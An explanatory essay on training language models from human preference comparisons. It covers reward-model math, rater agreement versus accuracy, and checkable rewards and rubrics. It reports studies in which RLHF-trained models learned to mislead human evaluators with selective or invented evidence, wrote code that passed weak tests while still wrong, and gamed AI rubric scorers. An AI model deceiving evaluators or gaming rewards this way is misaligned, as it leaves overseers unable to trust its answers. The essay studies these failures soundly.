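Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train AI systems on tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't demonstrate it, such as controlling a simulated robot with many joints and a body unlike a human's. A rater watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one. The researchers used about 900 of these choices, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

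People can demonstrate ordinary writing, so that reason doesn't apply to it. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and gave other reasons for using comparisons. A model that learns by imitation gets no signal that inventing a fact is worse than choosing a different synonym, and it copies bad demonstrations along with good ones. The researchers also expected comparisons to work better than demonstrations on tasks that take a lot of skill or time to demonstrate well.

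In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a model to search the web and answer questions with quotations from the pages it found. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations because the model initially could not operate the browser. They thought imitation alone was unlikely to make the model much better than the people it imitated, so they also collected about 21,500 comparisons.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same combination to requests from OpenAI's customers to train models called InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Meta also used a large amount of preference data to train the chat models described in *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023).

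Jan Leike worked on both the 2017 paper and InstructGPT. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, a later essay on why evaluation is easier than generation, he predicted that models would eventually learn to fool their human evaluators.

### How choices become a reward

The raters' choices train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer *a* a score *r*(*a*). The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the difference between their scores:

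P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is the logistic function. If two answers have equal scores, raters should choose each half the time. They should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if it leads by 1 point, and 88% of the time if it leads by 2. Chess ratings use the same idea to predict who will win a game.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model by minimising the average of −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)) over all comparisons. This penalises the reward model for giving low probabilities to the choices raters made. Developers then adjust the main model so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

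Suppose that raters compare two answers to the question about the tool dealer. One says fluently that there is no contract because the builder paid nothing for the promise. The other gives the right answer, with a clumsy account of the exception for merchants. The raters can't see the error, and 60% prefer the fluent answer. If *d* is the fluent answer's lead in reward, the fitted model minimises

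−0.6 log σ(*d*) − 0.4 log(1 − σ(*d*))

The minimum is where σ(*d*) = 0.6, so *d* = ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and the wrong answer gets the higher reward. Asking more raters of the same kind would only make the estimate of 0.41 more precise. Using the majority verdict of three raters would increase the wrong answer's lead to 0.61, because it would win 65% of the time.

Training can make a model almost certain to give the wrong answer, even when that answer leads by only 0.41. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues did this by subtracting β log(π/π₀) from the reward, where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the model gives an answer before and after training. The best policy under this rule multiplies the starting odds of the wrong answer by 1.5 to the power of 1/β. The results below assume that the model gives the wrong answer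 30% of the time before training.

| Penalty (β) | Chance of the wrong answer at the optimum |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% |

Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs. Real training may stop short of the optimum, and a real model chooses among far more than two answers. But the example shows that a mild preference that most raters would hardly notice in themselves can make a mostly right model almost always wrong.

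Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that raters choose at random 10% of the time, since people make some mistakes however obvious the better option is. This assumption accounts for careless errors, but not for a mistake that most raters share.

### Whether comparing is quicker

People argue that comparisons are quicker, more consistent or more accurate than the alternatives, but evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others.

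Comparisons had a clear speed advantage for the simulated robots, where contractors needed three to five seconds for each one and whole experiments took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. The advantage was much smaller for WebGPT, where a demonstration took about 15 minutes and a comparison about 10. At these rates, the WebGPT contractors spent roughly 1,550 hours on demonstrations and 3,600 on comparisons. Speed alone was a weak reason to prefer comparisons there, because a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration records every search, quotation and sentence.

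Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by having raters rank four to nine answers at once. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs. But the pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them together as if they were separate examples, the reward model overfitted. It learned quirks of the data that didn't carry over to new answers.

The fairest test of comparisons against demonstrations would spend the same amount on collecting each. Stiennon and colleagues say they didn't run such a test because it would have been too expensive. Their models beat the human-written summaries in the dataset, but Reddit users wrote those summaries for their own posts, probably often in a hurry. Careful writers paid for thousands of hours might have produced much better examples for the models to imitate.

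How long a comparison takes also depends on how much the rater checks. Nakano and colleagues had raters judge whether each claim was supported by a reliable quoted source or was common knowledge. They did not require raters to research whether an answer was true, since this would have been "difficult and subjective". Relying on quoted sources makes sense, given that fact-checkers in other experiments did well with source passages. But the model being judged had picked the passages, and Nakano and colleagues warn that their procedure rewards it for cherry-picking evidence that raters will find convincing. Checking can be very slow without such shortcuts, as it was for the experts who marked proofs for Hard2Verify.

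### Whether comparing is more consistent

Christiano and colleagues reported that, in their experience, people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores, but they did not measure this. It is plausible, because one rater's 7 may be another's 5 even when both prefer the same clip. They did test whether comparisons are better for training than scores, using a program that knew the true score in place of a human rater. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, but neither method was consistently better on Atari games. These findings are about comparisons and scores, so they don't show whether comparisons are better than demonstrations.

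In the three OpenAI projects on language, two raters who compared the same answers agreed between 72% and 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The researchers did no better on summaries, agreeing with each other on 73% of a set of comparisons.

Agreement says little about accuracy. If two raters each choose the better answer with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

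*q*² + (1 − *q*)²

An agreement rate of 73% then implies that *q* is about 0.84 or about 0.16, so the same rate could come from raters who are right 84% of the time or wrong 84% of the time. If 90% of raters fell for the fluent answer about the tool dealer, two raters would agree 82% of the time, more often than the raters in any of these projects.

In an earlier OpenAI project, raters had approved of summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained their own raters closely, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often raters agreed with researchers. This works if the researchers can judge the answers themselves, as they can with a summary of a Reddit post. For answers about surgery or contract law, they would need a specialist to tell them whether the raters were right.

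### Whether comparing is more accurate

A rater's preference reflects accuracy along with everything else the rater likes. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' examples, a post described a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 and who was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Four raters preferred a summary that wrongly said she had doubts about trying on dresses, while three preferred one that was entirely accurate but missed the point of the post. Both choices are defensible, but the reward model is trained only on which summary won, so it would learn from the majority that the inaccurate one was better.

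Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much factual errors affect people's ratings of AI outputs. One group of crowdworkers marked the outputs for ten kinds of error, and a different group rated their overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the request lowered them much less.

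The researchers then varied the tone. Hidden instructions told the models to respond either cautiously, as if they didn't know the subject, or authoritatively and persuasively. The researchers checked a sample of the outputs themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also thought that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when the researchers had found fewer. (The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.)

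These crowdworkers saw answers in pairs but scored each one separately, and the researchers who supplied the standard of comparison knew what they hoped to find. Still, there is no obvious reason why choosing between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant right one would remove the bias. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2's chat model was more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings. They treat this as preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive than their quality warrants.

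In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, using rewards meant to imitate human judgment. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program.

Training raised people's approval rate for the outputs by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more likely to be correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted rose by 24 points on the stories, from 41% to 65%, and by 18 points on the programs. On the stories, *b*, the accuracy on wrong answers, fell from 0.59 to 0.35. Each answer was a choice between two options, so random guessing would have caught about half of the errors, more than the readers caught after training.

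The comparison uses only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the new wrong answers can't have been more convincing just because the questions were harder. Nobody had told the models to deceive, but on the stories they had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

The time limits probably made the effect larger than it would be for a reader with more time, and the models were small even for 2024. The result shows that ordinary training on approval can make errors harder to catch, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in a current model.

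### The defence that raters need only be right on average

Comparisons can train a model to be far more reliable than its raters, so the case for them doesn't require raters to be right every time. In the example about the tool dealer, suppose 60% of raters prefer the right answer. A model that initially gives this answer 30% of the time would, at the optimum with β = 0.05, give it 99.9% of the time.

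Raters also don't need to be able to write the answers they choose. WebGPT's best version wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model picked one. Raters preferred the picked answer 68% of the time over one from the version trained only to imitate people. They preferred it 56% of the time, counting ties as half, over one by the people who had written the demonstrations. Summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' larger model beat the human-written ones about 65% of the time, even after the researchers corrected for length.

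Wen and colleagues found that raters' approval can rise without any gain in accuracy, so these percentages call for caution. But some of the gains in these projects were in truthfulness. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test built around common misconceptions. When a task supplied the relevant text, such as an article to summarise, InstructGPT added invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters can spot such inventions by checking the text, so one would expect their preferences to reward accuracy on these tasks.

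Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but mistakes that raters share do not. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence choices and the work of their less reliable raters still improved the reward model. Taking the majority verdict of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, less than the 81% or so expected if the raters' disagreements with the researchers had been independent.

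Raters might be right on 70% of all comparisons because they judge everyday questions well, and still prefer the wrong answer to most questions about surgery. One hope is that a reward model trained on questions people can judge will learn to favour true answers even on questions they can't judge. It might instead learn to favour whatever raters like, such as a confident tone. InstructGPT, for example, sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it said that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging because they had told raters to reward humility about what one can know.

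Even when raters are right on average, the reward model is an imperfect copy of their judgment. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarization models, each optimized more strongly for the reward. Raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, until a higher reward predicted a less popular summary. Collecting new comparisons during training helps, because raters can object to whatever the model has started doing. When Christiano and colleagues used only early comparisons to train a system to play the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the same rally repeated endlessly.

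### Checkable rewards, rubrics and other raters in 2025 and 2026

In mathematics and programming, developers now often use a program to check answers, either by comparing them with a known solution or by running tests on the code. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, credit this method with significant gains in both fields. It doesn't depend on raters being able to judge the answers, but the tests must cover everything that matters. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment illustrates the risk. Its automatic check rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34. The researchers chose this rule to imitate people, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. After training, the model wrote programs that passed people's tests but were still partly wrong.

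Most expert questions outside these fields have no such test. Developers can then hire specialists as raters, which assumes that experts can check answers faster than they can write them, rather than that laypeople can check answers they couldn't write. This is a much safer assumption, although careful expert checking can be slow and therefore expensive. Ouyang and colleagues took a cheaper approach and generally told raters to skip questions that needed expertise they lacked. This avoids collecting bad judgments but leaves the model with no direct feedback on its answers to those questions.

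A specialist can also write a rubric, a checklist that others can apply many times. For the tool dealer's question, it might award points for naming the rule about merchants and for checking that the promise was in writing and signed. A layperson could apply most of that. But the specialist has to anticipate what a good answer contains, and an answer could meet every item and still include a false statement the rubric doesn't cover.

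In practice, an AI model often applies the rubric. Motwani and colleagues found that a fixed rubric stops working after a few hundred steps of training. In their experiment on short stories, the model being trained learned what the AI rater scored highly, so its score under the rubric kept climbing almost to the maximum, but its stories showed no consistent improvement in separate comparisons with the starting model's.

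The researchers' solution is to use comparisons again, but without human raters during training. A frozen copy of the starting model compares the new model's stories in pairs, using one criterion from the rubric at a time. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion and give it half the total weight, so the scoring changes before the model can exploit it. Training continued to help for more than 1,000 steps, and people preferred the resulting stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. The method also raised scores on HealthBench, a test of conversations about health, by 14.6%.

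Motwani and colleagues' explanation is that a model can recognise a better story than it can reliably write, which applies this section's opening assumption to an AI. They tested this by having a model write several stories, compare them in pairs and pick the best. The judge, GPT-5.2, preferred the chosen story to a single attempt more than half the time. The chosen story's win rate rose with the number of stories, and was higher for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

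By their definition, a gap between checking and generation exists whenever the chosen output is better on average than a single attempt. Picking at random would match a single attempt, so a model that identifies the better of two stories 51% of the time would normally have a gap. Even this small advantage can be enough to improve a model through training, for the same reason that raters need only be right on average. But a gap doesn't imply that the model, or a person in its place, could tell whether a particular answer about surgery is correct.
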